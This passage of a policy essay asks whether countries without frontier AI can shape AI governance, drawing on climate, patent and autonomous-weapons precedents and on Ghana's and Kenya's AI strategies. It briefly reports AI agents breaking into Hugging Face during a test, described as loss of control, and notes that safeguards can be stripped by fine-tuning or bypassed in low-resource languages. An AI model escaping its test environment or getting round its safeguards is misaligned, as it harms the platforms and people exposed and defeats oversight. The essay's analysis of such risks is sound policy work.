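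The brief gives less support to the idea that safety can wait. The panel wanted effective guardrails for frontier models before and during deployment, alongside work on local capacity, and it counted the ability to evaluate and govern AI as part of that capacity. Systems are also arriving before the groundwork is finished. A UNDP speaker in a United Nations transcript described AI entering countries through government purchasing and outside vendors faster than institutions can keep up. A ministry in a capital with reliable electricity can buy a fraud detection system years before power lines reach the villages where its benefit claimants live.

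### Whether safety helps development

Some safety advocates reject the supposed trade-off between safety and innovation. Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) call it a "false dichotomy" in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*. They argue that trained people, laws and a culture of safety help a country build a lasting AI industry, and that people will not use AI systems they don't trust. They want national AI strategies to pay much more attention to safety, and regional bodies to pool scientific talent.

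*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica. The attack hit more than twenty government agencies, led to a national emergency and cost the economy around 2.4% of annual GDP. AI is making such attacks easier, so spending on security can protect schools and clinics as well as computers. One other figure in the article is wrong. It puts the cost of cybercrime in Africa in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but Africa's GDP is trillions of dollars, so $4.12 billion is well under 1% of it.

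They also credit security and institutional backing for the success of M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service. This is good evidence for practical safeguards, since people would not have trusted M-PESA with their wages if it had lost their money. But the case for detailed early regulation gets less support from it, because M-PESA started in 2007, before Kenya had a law on mobile payments. Their other example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. They blame a failure to consider local risks, which is close to Orembo's complaint.

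These cases make it plausible that safety can pay for itself, but none compares a dollar spent on AI safety with a dollar spent on electricity. A ministry about to buy an insecure payment system doesn't have to choose between safety and development, but a ministry deciding whether to fund a rural power line or an expert on deceptive AI does.

The two camps disagree less about what to study than their slogans suggest. Wiaterek and Perlo advise researchers in Global Majority countries not to copy existing safety work. They recommend measuring AI's effect on the informal economy and testing models in local languages. Orembo would probably agree with both recommendations.

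Another reply is that frontier risks are no longer only in the future. The UN panel's first brief, in September 2026, followed a break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents during a test that OpenAI had started. Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow if a system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory" (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). A start-up in Accra that keeps its work on such a platform is exposed to the same agents as one in Paris, so describing the dispute as one between present harms and future risks is misleading.

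A poor country may also find less help when something goes wrong. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill argued that the risks can spread anywhere, even though only a few countries may develop the models. This is a good reason for a poor country to keep backups and train people to respond to attacks, whatever its other priorities, but it does not show that the country's officials could make the next break-in less likely.

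### One programme for both kinds of risk

A government can reduce some local harms and some frontier risks with the same work, most clearly through procurement. At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November, an interviewer asked Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency. She agreed and said it had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A standard government contract could require a kill switch, access for independent testers, prompt notice of serious failures and publication of test results. The same terms would suit a model that scores children and an AI agent that handles tax payments.

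Galdon Clavell and Magaard also recommend procurement, partly because they expect purchasing rules to survive changes of government better than separate AI laws. Such rules could also reward careful developers. In thirteen light assessments across sub-Saharan Africa and Asia-Pacific, Eticas found project teams willing to open their data and code to outsiders, but a team that fixed every problem gained no advantage in winning contracts or funding.

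A small country may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, so it might have to buy jointly with its neighbours or ask its lenders to insist on them. The off switch is useful only if staff can still do the work by hand. Procurement rules do nothing about a free chatbot on someone's phone or a fraudster abroad using a cloned voice.

The overlap is less complete for incident reporting. At the same summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres argued that greater openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). One small office could take reports from a bank attacked by AI agents and from a hospital where a translation program had confused two drugs. The office would probably hear nothing about the child-welfare model, because a family whose child is missing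 from the list does not know the list exists, and the social worker has no reason to suspect a mistake. Finding that kind of harm takes a planned audit.

Testing in local languages may be the best shared investment. The UN panel found that models perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. Native Hausa speakers could write one set of questions to check whether a model gives the right dose of a medicine in Hausa and whether it refuses dangerous requests as reliably as it does in English. The first result matters most to a clinic in Kano, but the second matters to everyone, because anyone could translate a request into Hausa to get round the safeguards. Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, which could share the cost among many governments. The institute would still need companies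 to let it test their models, which they currently do voluntarily.

After paying for the shared work, a government has to choose how to spend what is left. Suppose it has $400,000 a year for AI governance (all figures are invented). It spends $80,000 on a procurement lawyer, $120,000 on an incident office and $100,000 on language tests. The last $100,000 could buy either an audit of the welfare system or a specialist to follow frontier AI and represent the country abroad. The audit is probably the better purchase if the welfare system affects a million people and the minister has agreed to publish the results, but it may achieve very little if the minister intends to withhold the report.

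Even if a foreign funder offers to pay for the specialist, the conflict may remain. If the funder hires the only person who could do either job, the welfare system may go without an auditor even though the government can afford one.

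## Can countries without frontier AI affect how it is governed?

A specialist who represents a poor country abroad is useful mainly if other governments or AI companies sometimes act differently as a result. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) gives the fullest argument that this could happen. The paper focuses on preventing a global catastrophe from AI that pursues goals nobody intended. It describes four ways Global South countries might matter: companies might train models in data centres on their territory, hire their workers to judge a model's answers, or release models that their programmers can modify, and the countries can help write international rules.

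India and Singapore are the leading examples. Singapore is one of the richest countries per person, and it came third in the 2023 Global AI Index, which ranked Kenya last of 62. India is much poorer but has an enormous market. An approach that works for either country may not be available to Malawi.

### Hosting the computers

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips running together for weeks or months, and the country that hosts them has legal power over the data centre. Abungu and colleagues suggest that its government could require operators to report large training runs and check who their customers are. It could also inspect data centres at random and require anyone using a government supercomputer to pause training if a model showed dangerous abilities.

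In 2023, India had a reasonable prospect of hosting AI training. One of its government supercomputers ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there over ten years. Distance from users was not a major obstacle, because a model does not need to exchange data with them constantly during training.

Abungu and colleagues used an estimate that a data centre needed at least 10 megawatts to train the most capable models. Companies now plan single sites of a gigawatt, a hundred times as much. India and a few other countries can supply that much power, but Malawi cannot.

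A host also needs chips, and the United States controls exports of the best ones. Abungu and colleagues thought India was unlikely to lose access. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including India and Singapore. India kept its access only because the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

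Timing affects a host's bargaining power too. Before construction, a company can compare countries, and a country that demands inspections may lose the project to one that offers a tax break. Once the company has spent billions on a building, the government can ask for more. Even then, the company could train its next model elsewhere and use the Indian site to answer customers' questions.

Abungu and colleagues accept that American regulation would probably remain the main restraint on American companies, with hosts helping to enforce it. Hosts currently have little to enforce. At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release, but Chatham House notes that this is voluntary.

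### Supplying human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a model that can already write. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people mark the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the first model so that it gives answers the second one scores highly.

Workers in Kenya, Uganda and India have done some of this labelling. Abungu and colleagues report that Sama, an OpenAI contractor, paid labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. They propose that governments raise minimum wages, require psychological support, and tax the contractors more heavily. The workers would benefit, and the higher cost would make highly capable AI harder to build.

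The extra cost would be tiny, however. Suppose a company employs 1,000 labellers at $15 a day for 250 days, for a total of $3.75 million (the numbers of workers and days are invented). If a new law doubled their wages, the company would pay another $3.75 million, less than 0.4% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

An AI developer could also hire labellers elsewhere. OpenAI used only 40 labellers for one important study, hired through two international platforms, and Anthropic used workers in the United States for another. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya with little warning. Developers also have more substitutes for human labellers than they did in 2023. AI models can judge answers, and software can check a model's solutions to many mathematics and programming problems.

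Even if the cost rose enough to matter, developers might respond by cutting back on human feedback, which helps teach models to refuse harmful requests. They might then release a less safe model instead of a later one. Abungu and colleagues assume that companies would not want to release badly misaligned models. They also acknowledge that a government might refuse to drive business away, and suggest that aid and loan conditions could persuade it. Kenya would then be giving up jobs to serve a foreign donor's safety policy. Better pay and support for labellers are worthwhile because they help the workers, but they give Kenya little influence over OpenAI.

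### Controlling modified models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. A method called LoRA reduces the computing resources this takes by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. A later version, QLoRA, cut the memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, so one chip was enough.

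Fine-tuning can make a model look better than it is. Researchers made a chatbot called Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. When they used GPT-4 as a judge, it rated Vicuna's answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. More targeted tests found that such imitations had copied ChatGPT's confident style much better than its abilities. Abungu and colleagues point to more careful methods that do improve ability. The more immediate danger is that someone fine-tunes a capable model to ignore its safeguards.

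Their proposed rules would require developers who modify the most advanced models to assess the risks and report any problems to a government agency. A developer would need approval to release a model if the assessment found severe risk. They concede that this requires a well-funded and competent agency, which most Global South countries lack.

Removing a model's safeguards can take only one chip, so any agency will also struggle to find the programmers who do it. If programmers in 100 countries can do this and 99 of the governments stop all of theirs, the dangerous version can still come from the remaining country, and people everywhere can download it. Many more countries can host this work than can host a gigawatt data centre, but each has less control over the outcome.

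A few companies make the initial decision to publish a model's weights. Meta was the most prominent of them in 2023. Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models, so if the Nigerian government wanted different release rules, it would have to persuade Chinese developers or officials.

### Climate negotiations

Most lower-resource countries can influence how frontier AI is governed only through international negotiations, where they can vote, argue and refuse to sign. Abungu and colleagues think these countries have the most influence through narratives, or shared accounts of what a problem is and who should solve it. The researchers' main example is the idea that cutting carbon emissions too quickly would keep poor countries poor.

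Campaigners now apply to AI the burden-sharing principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which the UN climate convention recognised in 1992. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued for it on behalf of developing countries at the Paris conference in 2015. The Paris Agreement restates the principle. It says developed countries should lead with absolute, economy-wide emissions cuts, but only encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts.

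Abungu and colleagues have "no doubt" that India's insistence made a big difference. India was defending a principle that was more than twenty years old, but rich countries wanted to weaken it, so defending it mattered. India was also the world's third-largest emitter, and an agreement without it would have achieved much less. No lower-resource country has a comparable position in AI.

Small island states are a better comparison for countries without frontier AI. They produce almost no emissions, yet they changed the goal that the world uses to judge climate policy. They campaigned for years for a 1.5°C limit on global warming, and the Paris Agreement commits governments to pursue efforts to stay within it.

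The powerful countries were harder to influence. Shortly before the conference adopted the Paris text, American negotiators found that it said developed countries "shall" lead with absolute emissions cuts. This could have created a legal obligation requiring Senate approval, so they had the word changed to "should". The United States left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month it also announced its withdrawal from several other international organisations, conventions and treaties (Fernández, 2026, *Can Multilateralism’s Legitimacy Crisis Be Fixed with More Representation?*). 2024 was the first calendar year in which the world's average temperature exceeded the 1.5°C limit.

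The climate case also shows that poorer countries may use their influence to weaken rules. Abungu and colleagues worry that governments that see highly capable AI as essential to development will support looser international rules, or relax their own privacy and labour laws to attract developers. At the UN in September, Nigeria refused to give in to "paranoia" about AI, which suggests the worry is justified.

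### Medicines and patents

The TRIPS agreement of 1994 required members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. By the end of the decade, HIV was killing huge numbers of people in southern Africa, and the patented drugs to treat it cost more than $10,000 per patient a year. In June 2001, African governments and 17 others, including Brazil, India and Jamaica, asked the WTO to confirm that countries could put public health first.

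They largely succeeded. In November 2001, WTO members declared at Doha that governments could decide for themselves when to issue a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In August 2003, WTO members agreed to let countries without drug factories import medicines made under such a licence.

In this case, powerful actors did change their conduct. In April 2001, after protests around the world, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa over a law that made cheaper medicines easier to obtain. Prices fell steeply. Even so, the United States kept seeking stricter patent terms in trade agreements with individual countries.

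Developing countries had a good argument and a known source of cheap drugs. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla had offered a year's treatment for $350. Countries without such a manufacturer gained less from Doha. In the first two decades of the import scheme, only Rwanda used it to bring in medicine.

A lower-resource country has no similar threat against a frontier AI company. A patent describes how to make the drug, so a competent factory with permission can copy it. A company keeps the weights of a closed model secret, so a government could license a local firm to copy the model but couldn't supply the weights. Open models are the nearest equivalent to generic drugs. They may be good enough for many public services, and a ministry that can use one can more easily refuse a bad contract. But this affects the price and terms of AI products much more than how companies build the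 next model.

Coalitions like the one at Doha may also be harder to form today. *Should BRICS+ Lead the Global South?* (Sundaram, 2026) argues that leadership of the Global South has gradually declined since the 1980s. But the decline alone cannot have prevented such coalitions, since the Doha declaration and the Paris Agreement both came after it began.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the closest precedent because they involve both AI and the military plans of great powers. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. In 2013 governments agreed to discuss them under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and for years the talks did not lead to treaty negotiations.

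Smaller states then organised by region. In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a conference where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent negotiations on a binding agreement. Caribbean governments issued their own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago that September. The Philippines hosted a meeting for Asia and the Pacific in December. In April 2024, West African states met in Sierra Leone and called for a treaty.

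The campaign also moved to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York open to every member state. Countries did not simply divide into the Global South and the great powers, since Austria, a rich country, led the work on both resolutions, and India joined Russia in opposing the first. The United States supported both resolutions but voted against the next one in 2025.

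On 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text, and that the conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

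The campaign seems to have had some effect, since the shorter timetable is closer to what the smaller states wanted than to what Washington proposed. It is hard to say how much credit belongs to Costa Rica or Sierra Leone, and how much to Austria, the UN secretary-general or years of campaigning by charities. The smaller states have not yet won anything on the point that matters most to the great powers, which is whether the rules will bind them. The consensus requirement also lets Washington and Moscow block the final text.

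The supporters could still write a treaty elsewhere, as opponents of anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States never joined that treaty but barely used such mines for decades afterwards, which many campaigners credit to the stigma the treaty created. In 2024, however, it supplied some to Ukraine. A treaty can therefore influence a power that stays outside it, though perhaps only until that power needs the weapon. A training run would also be harder to stigmatize, because it injures nobody at the time and most people never see it.

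### China's new organisation

Some governments are joining a new body that China leads. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), Beijing proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names signatories from China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian founders. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Ethiopia and Cameroon among the African founders, and BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists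 South Africa.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. The ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and China was the first to approve the agreement. Its legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to begin full operations.

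*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the most specific official account of what members will receive. The organisation will prioritise capacity building through training, technical cooperation, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that need AI products and skills with those that can supply them, and encourage shared open-source projects. Finally, it will support the UN's work on AI governance.

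China made separate promises to developing countries at the same time. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places over five years, along with AI cooperation centres involving the BRICS countries and the African Union, and wider access to weather warnings that use AI. Fudan University in Shanghai launched a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South. If China divided the training places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each country would get seven or eight a year. That would make little difference in India, but eight trained officials could double or triple the number of AI specialists in a small ministry.

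All of this resembles what developing countries requested at the UN dialogue in Geneva a few days earlier. It gives members practical help, but no obvious influence over frontier AI. Neither the ministry's statement on the signing nor the report by 孙 and 周 mentions any power to inspect Chinese models or delay their release. According to 孙 and 周, joining will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. This reassures Laos, but also China, the only founding member with leading AI companies. But the agreement includes decision-making procedures, so members may be able to add obligations later if China consents.

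### Whether the West could have prevented it

Adan warned in 2023 that neglected countries might drift towards a rival coalition, and that warning now looks right. But it is far from clear that earlier invitations from Western governments would have kept them out of this one.

Xi had announced his plan for global AI governance in October 2023, shortly before the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the new organisation a "natural development" of that plan. Britain invited China, Brazil and Indonesia to Bletchley, and all three signed the summit's declaration, yet Brazil and Indonesia joined the Chinese body. A larger role in Western meetings would hardly have changed the decisions of Russia, Belarus or Iran to join.

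Being included might have mattered more to countries such as Laos, Ethiopia and Cameroon, which Britain did not invite. But money and training would probably have persuaded even these countries more than an invitation to discuss frontier risks. A country can also accept both, because members remain free to cooperate with anyone else.

India's absence also suggests that being included isn't the only thing that determines where countries take part. India had joined the Western summits and hosted one, but it also has a border dispute with China and strategic reasons to keep its distance. The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that security concerns and geopolitical ties kept India out, and warns that staying out could reduce its influence over AI rules.

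Fernández argues that the United States would do more for international cooperation by engaging with the Global South's demands for reform than by discouraging alternative institutions. That may be good advice now that the organisation exists. Western governments could offer the same countries more training or better access to models, which might help a ministry in Vientiane or Dar es Salaam get better terms from both sides. But the ministry would be bargaining over how it uses AI, and neither side has offered it a say in what their companies build.

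### Bargaining for access

Governments can now also bargain for access to restricted models. When Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly, it gave access to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. According to Chatham House, Britain's AI Security Institute later tested the model, and Anthropic offered the EU access after talks and reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own restricted cybersecurity model.

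The recipients all had something that the companies valued. Britain has experts who can test a model and publish a credible result, and the EU has a large market and the power to fine companies. The Financial Stability Board can reach many central banks at once. Most lower-resource countries have none of these, and a promise to use AI responsibly is unlikely to replace them.

Chatham House says middle powers can either align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access, or coordinate with one another. It recommends coordination and suggests that a bloc could appeal to two interests it shares with AI companies. One is trust, since governments are also customers. The other is stability, because a successful attack on widely used software can spread across borders. In 2017 a single piece of malicious code infected more than 200,000 computer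 systems and disrupted hospitals across England.

Poor countries gain little market power by acting together. In the earlier example, an AI company with worldwide sales of $30 billion earned $3 million in Malawi. Twenty markets of that size would bring in $60 million, or 0.2% of its sales, so the company could ignore a threat by all twenty countries to stop buying.

Countries without frontier AI have a better argument when they appeal to stability. Suppose the central banks of southern Africa use the same payment software, and a company's restricted AI model finds a serious flaw in it. The central banks could ask the company for early warning and a tested repair without asking for access to the model. Agreeing would require little of the company, and refusing would leave thousands of banks open to an attack that might spread to its larger customers. A regional group could also give the company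 one trained contact who can be reached at night, instead of a dozen unmonitored inboxes.

The group could build on the existing network of government AI testing institutes, which Chatham House proposes using to share information about threats and support cross-border response teams. Chatham House also recommends emergency backchannels in countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Britain. However, the network was not built for political action. Kenya is also its only African member, so a warning might reach Kenya hours or days before it reached Malawi.

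Even a successful bargain could be fragile, because a company may be unable to keep its promise. The US government has already used export controls to cut off foreign access to an Anthropic model. A narrow agreement to share warnings and repairs seems more likely to survive than a right to use the model, because the United States also benefits when other countries fix software that Americans use. It would protect people in lower-resource countries, but it would not affect which models companies train or when they release them. The record so far supports Leicht's doubt that outsiders can do much about those decisions.

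### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence of influence would be a frontier developer changing how it trained or released a model because a country without frontier AI required it. India could test this by demanding inspections at a gigawatt data centre. If the company accepted them and trained an important model there, that would show that hosting data centres gives at least large countries some influence. If it used the site only to serve customers, or moved to a country that asked for less, hosting would look like a weak source of influence even for India. Neither result would be good evidence about a smaller country such as Malawi.

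The autonomous-weapons talks are due to produce a text by late 2028. Smaller states will have shown considerable influence if the text is binding, the United States and Russia accept it, and their armed forces then cancel or redesign a weapon. If the text is binding but the great powers reject it, researchers would have to look for the kind of restraint that followed the landmine treaty. A non-binding text that only describes what armies already do would count against the multilateral route, since smaller states have seldom campaigned so hard on a question about AI.

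Votes in which members want something that China does not would best show whether the World AI Cooperation Organization gives them influence. Suppose Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa asked Chinese developers to publish safety tests in members' languages before releasing an open model. If the developers began doing so, membership would have brought influence as well as training. If no member ever asked, we would learn very little about whether China would have agreed.

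The earliest evidence may come from bargaining over access, perhaps after the next serious flaw is found in widely used software. Someone would need to record when Anthropic or OpenAI warned the British and Kenyan governments, and when a bank in Malawi first heard about the flaw. If members of a regional group with an agreement received the fix days earlier than similar countries outside the group, coordination would have worked.

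In each case, researchers would also have to find out why the decision changed. A company might admit inspectors because its insurer insisted, and a great power might accept limits on a weapon because it no longer wanted it. Interviews with the decision-makers, and drafts from before and after the poorer countries intervened, would help to show whether those countries influenced the decision.

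## What became of early AI strategies in Africa

A country with no influence abroad could still benefit from early engagement if its officials later use the preparation. Several African governments started unusually early. Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018, and Kenya appointed a taskforce on AI and blockchain (a way of keeping shared records that makes tampering hard to hide) that same year. Rwanda and Ghana were working on AI policies in 2022, when few people outside the field had used a chatbot. Enough time has passed to see whether later officials used this work, whether anyone funded its implementation, and whether it led to enforced rules.

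### Ghana's two strategies

Ghana allows the closest comparison because its government has written two AI strategies. The first, the *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023) from the Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation, covered 2023 to 2033. Its steering committee met in March 2022, and the drafters held more workshops until October and interviewed about 40 people. GIZ and Smart Africa, the digital development alliance, supported the work. The Future Society, a non-profit, guided the drafting, and its team included Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect.

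The strategy contained 31 recommendations under eight "pillars", ranging from courses for teachers to help for start-ups bidding for government contracts. A new Responsible AI Office was supposed to open within a year and draw up budgets. The ministry gave no total cost, but it listed two threats that turned out to matter: too little investment in the strategy and the short life of donor-funded projects.

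Ghana's cabinet did not approve a strategy until February 2026, after a change of government. John Mahama's party won the December 2024 election, and his communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, held new consultations in April 2025. According to KNUST, a university in Kumasi, its Responsible AI Lab coordinated the new draft with the ministry and the British High Commission. The government launched the strategy, which covers 2025 to 2035, in April 2026.

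The *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, is largely an expanded copy of the old text.

| | Text for 2023–2033 | Text for 2025–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pillars | Eight | The same eight |
| Recommendations | 31 | 73, including all of the original 31 |
| Body in charge | Responsible AI Office, within the first year | Responsible AI Authority, within the first year |
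| Training target | One million young people by 2033 | The same, plus 10,000 AI researchers by 2033 |
| Public money | No total | A fund of 5 billion cedis to 2030, then 15 billion to 2035 |

Some of the copying is careless. A heading reads "Ghana 2035", but the sentence below it still begins "By 2033". The figures for rural mobile coverage are unchanged. The account of public consultation describes the 2022 workshops but omits those of April 2025.

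The early work therefore survived a change of ruling party as text, but there is much less sign that anyone had carried it out. In the first version, the ministry planned to study the country's AI skills and start training young people in 2023, while the second version schedules both for 2025. The body in charge still had to be created. In April 2025, the researcher Thompson Gyedu Kwarkye reported in University College Dublin's *AI policies in Africa* that the structure of Ghana's proposed office was under legislative review.

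One programme did start, a scheme to train a million coders, the same number as in the 2023 target. George announced it at the consultations in April 2025, but Mahama had promised it in his election campaign, so it might well have gone ahead without a strategy.

The second version improves on the first by including a budget of five billion cedis, worth around $450 million in late 2025. The ministry suggests drawing on mining and oil revenue, but the money has not yet been appropriated, and nobody seems to have costed some of the new targets. For example, the ministry wants to raise the country's energy capacity by half to one "order of magnitude" every year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so even the lower rate would more than triple Ghana's capacity each year and multiply it by a hundred in four years.

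The ministry also wants a private Ghanaian laboratory to compete globally in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Yet the pages on risk have hardly changed since the first version. They cover bias, privacy, deepfakes, surveillance and lost jobs, and a new paragraph mentions a UNESCO assessment. They don't mention AI escaping human control, although the government now hopes to help build the kind of system that raises this worry. Araujo had feared that talk of catching up would crowd out safety. Ghana's second strategy is a fair example, even if the laboratory is unlikely to appear.

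So much of the text may have survived because some of the organisations behind it stayed when the politicians left. The Data Protection Commission coordinated both versions, GIZ supported both, and the first drafters had consulted the KNUST lab that later led the second draft. If this is right, a funder should place early work with a regulator or a university and not only with a minister's advisers. However, KNUST has an obvious interest in this explanation. Alternatively, officials with a deadline may have reused the nearest available document, and the outdated passages support this explanation. In the foreword, George names three earlier digital policies as foundations but does not mention the 2023 strategy.

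A readiness assessment is meant to come before a strategy, but Ghana's cabinet approved the country's AI strategy in February 2026, before the ministry and UNESCO met to discuss the assessment report. That meeting took place on 31 March, according to the Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications' *Ghana to Launch National AI Strategy on April 24* (2026).

### Two dates for one strategy

The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which uses information up to April 2026, dates Ghana's adoption of its AI strategy to 2023. The most likely reason is that the report used the date on the document, since its references cite the version for 2023 to 2033. That version looked finished and was circulating publicly. AGORA, an online database of AI policies, lists the text from Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation as "enacted" on 1 October 2023. Even the Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications' notice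 about the 2026 launch gives the old version's dates.

Counting strategies as a measure of progress depends on what adoption means. Ghana adopted its strategy in 2023 if a complete document is enough, but in 2026 if the cabinet must have agreed to act on it. For more than two years in between, the strategy committed the government to very little. Other entries in the OECD table also need care, because Zimbabwe appears under both 2023 and 2026, and Lesotho is listed both as having a strategy and as still developing its framework.

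### Kenya's blockchain taskforce

Kenya's early work left fewer traces. In a notice dated 28 February 2018, the technology minister, Joe Mucheru, appointed a taskforce headed by Bitange Ndemo, formerly the ministry's top civil servant, according to Baraka FM's *Bitange Ndemo to head digital technologies taskforce at ICT ministry* (2018). The taskforce had three months to write a fifteen-year plan. Mucheru explained the short deadline by saying that in his field "one year is almost equivalent to five years in the real world", quoted in Abacus' *Bitange Ndemo to head task force on block chain and artificial intelligence*.

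The minister received the report 17 months later, in July 2019. Part of the delay came after the report was written. In The Standard's *Blockchain taskforce ready with report*, a taskforce member says the report was finished and they had asked the minister for an appointment to hand it over.

Most of the report's main proposals were about blockchain. Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption* describes twelve recommendations, including recording land titles on a blockchain, paying farm subsidies in digital tokens, and raising public money by issuing a cryptocurrency. The taskforce also wanted the electoral commission to count votes with blockchain, starting with local elections. It cited Sierra Leone as having tried this, although Sierra Leone's electoral commission had denied using blockchain. AI had a smaller role, mainly in detecting fraud, helping doctors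 and training farmers.

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (March 2025) covers computing infrastructure, data, research, skills, regulation, investment and ethics. Its priority uses include a maternal health chatbot in local languages and a system that recommends fertiliser, but none of the blockchain schemes. It briefly mentions the 2019 report as a previous effort, for its point that regulators must protect consumers without stifling innovation.

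Both documents do share one idea, the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The taskforce recommended one for financial technology, and the strategy proposes them for AI. But governments around the world have adopted sandboxes, so the drafters could easily have found the idea elsewhere.

The people involved also changed. Korir (2019), in a note for the ministry, names the taskforce's chairman and 13 other members. None of them is among the seven technical experts, 24 working-group members and eight steering-committee members listed in the strategy. Some may have contributed through interviews or public meetings, which the lists do not cover. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, had an executive on the taskforce and two other employees in the working group, so a little knowledge may have passed between colleagues.

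Both documents were also tied to a president's programme. The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance's *Old Cracks New Tech* (2021) notes that the taskforce built its main proposals around the Big Four Agenda, the development plan of Uhuru Kenyatta's government. The 2025 strategy follows the "bottom-up" economic agenda of his successor, William Ruto. These ties probably helped each document get attention, but they gave the next government a reason to start again.

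Kenya has since moved fairly quickly. On 31 December 2025, the government announced a plan for carrying out the strategy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* (2025). *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, by CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes two draft policies, an AI bill and a cabinet committee to coordinate the work. In June, EY (2026) explained that the bill would create an AI commissioner and set extra requirements for high-risk systems. When the strategy came out, the minister had promised a bill within four months.

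Funding is the larger problem. To carry out its AI strategy, Kenya's government needs at least 152 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion) by 2030, half of it for infrastructure, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* reports that the government has not fully worked out how to raise the money.

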